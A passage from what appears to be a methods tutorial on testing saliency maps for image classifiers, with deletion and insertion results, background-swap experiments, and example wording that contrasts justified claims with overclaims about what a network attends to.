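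| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ both beat the random order, but Grad-CAM's broader maps did better on both tests. When the researchers kept only what each map highlighted, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 54% with Grad-CAM. Part of that difference arises because a more compact map keeps less of the image. Still, all the results fit the researchers' explanation that the network uses evidence from the whole hand and the sharper Grad-CAM++ maps omit some of it. The sharper maps would probably have had a higher foreground share, since the Grad-CAM maps extended somewhat beyond the hand.

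Kuturin and colleagues found a similar mismatch. A blob drawn in the centre of every image, without using the network, overlapped the altered regions much better than integrated gradients did (0.46 against 0.18, where 1 is perfect). But blurring the regions that integrated gradients ranked highest changed the network's output significantly more than blurring random regions did, while the difference for the blob was not significant.

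The deletion results make the sign-language maps more credible as a guide to what the network used in those images. They don't establish that the network ignores the background, because nobody put a different scene behind the hands. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.2% when Ahmed and Syfullah trained and tested on different signers, but the hands changed along with whatever was behind them, so the drop doesn't show whether the network used the background.

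### Wording the claim

Suppose the researcher in the worked example swaps the backgrounds of 1,000 photographs, and 13 right answers become wrong while 3 wrong answers become right. A justified report could read:

On 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, replacing a background from the object's own class with one from a random class lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point (95% interval 0.2 to 1.8). In gradient times input maps of the original photographs, objects filled 30% of the image and received 60% of the attribution, compared with 57% for an untrained network.

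This supports the accuracy claim for backgrounds of that kind, provided the researcher decided beforehand that a loss of up to 2 points was acceptable. It doesn't support the prediction claim for every photograph, because at least 16 predictions changed.

Without the background swap, the report should stop at the maps:

> Objects received 60% of the attribution, compared with 57% for an untrained network. This study did not test whether the background affects the predictions.

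*Where Not to Learn* (2026) trains networks to place their attribution on the object. It reports higher accuracy among images with well-placed attribution, but it also treats this as an association and states that agreement between attribution and mask does not prove that the network causally relies on the object.

An overclaim from the same figures would be:

> The saliency maps confirm that the classifier focuses on the object and ignores the background.

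The sentence specifies no replacement background, so a reader can't tell which result would prove it wrong. "Focuses on the object" describes the untrained network's maps almost as well as the trained network's. "Ignores the background" would be false for the classifier that produced the same table but lost 15 points of accuracy when the backgrounds changed.
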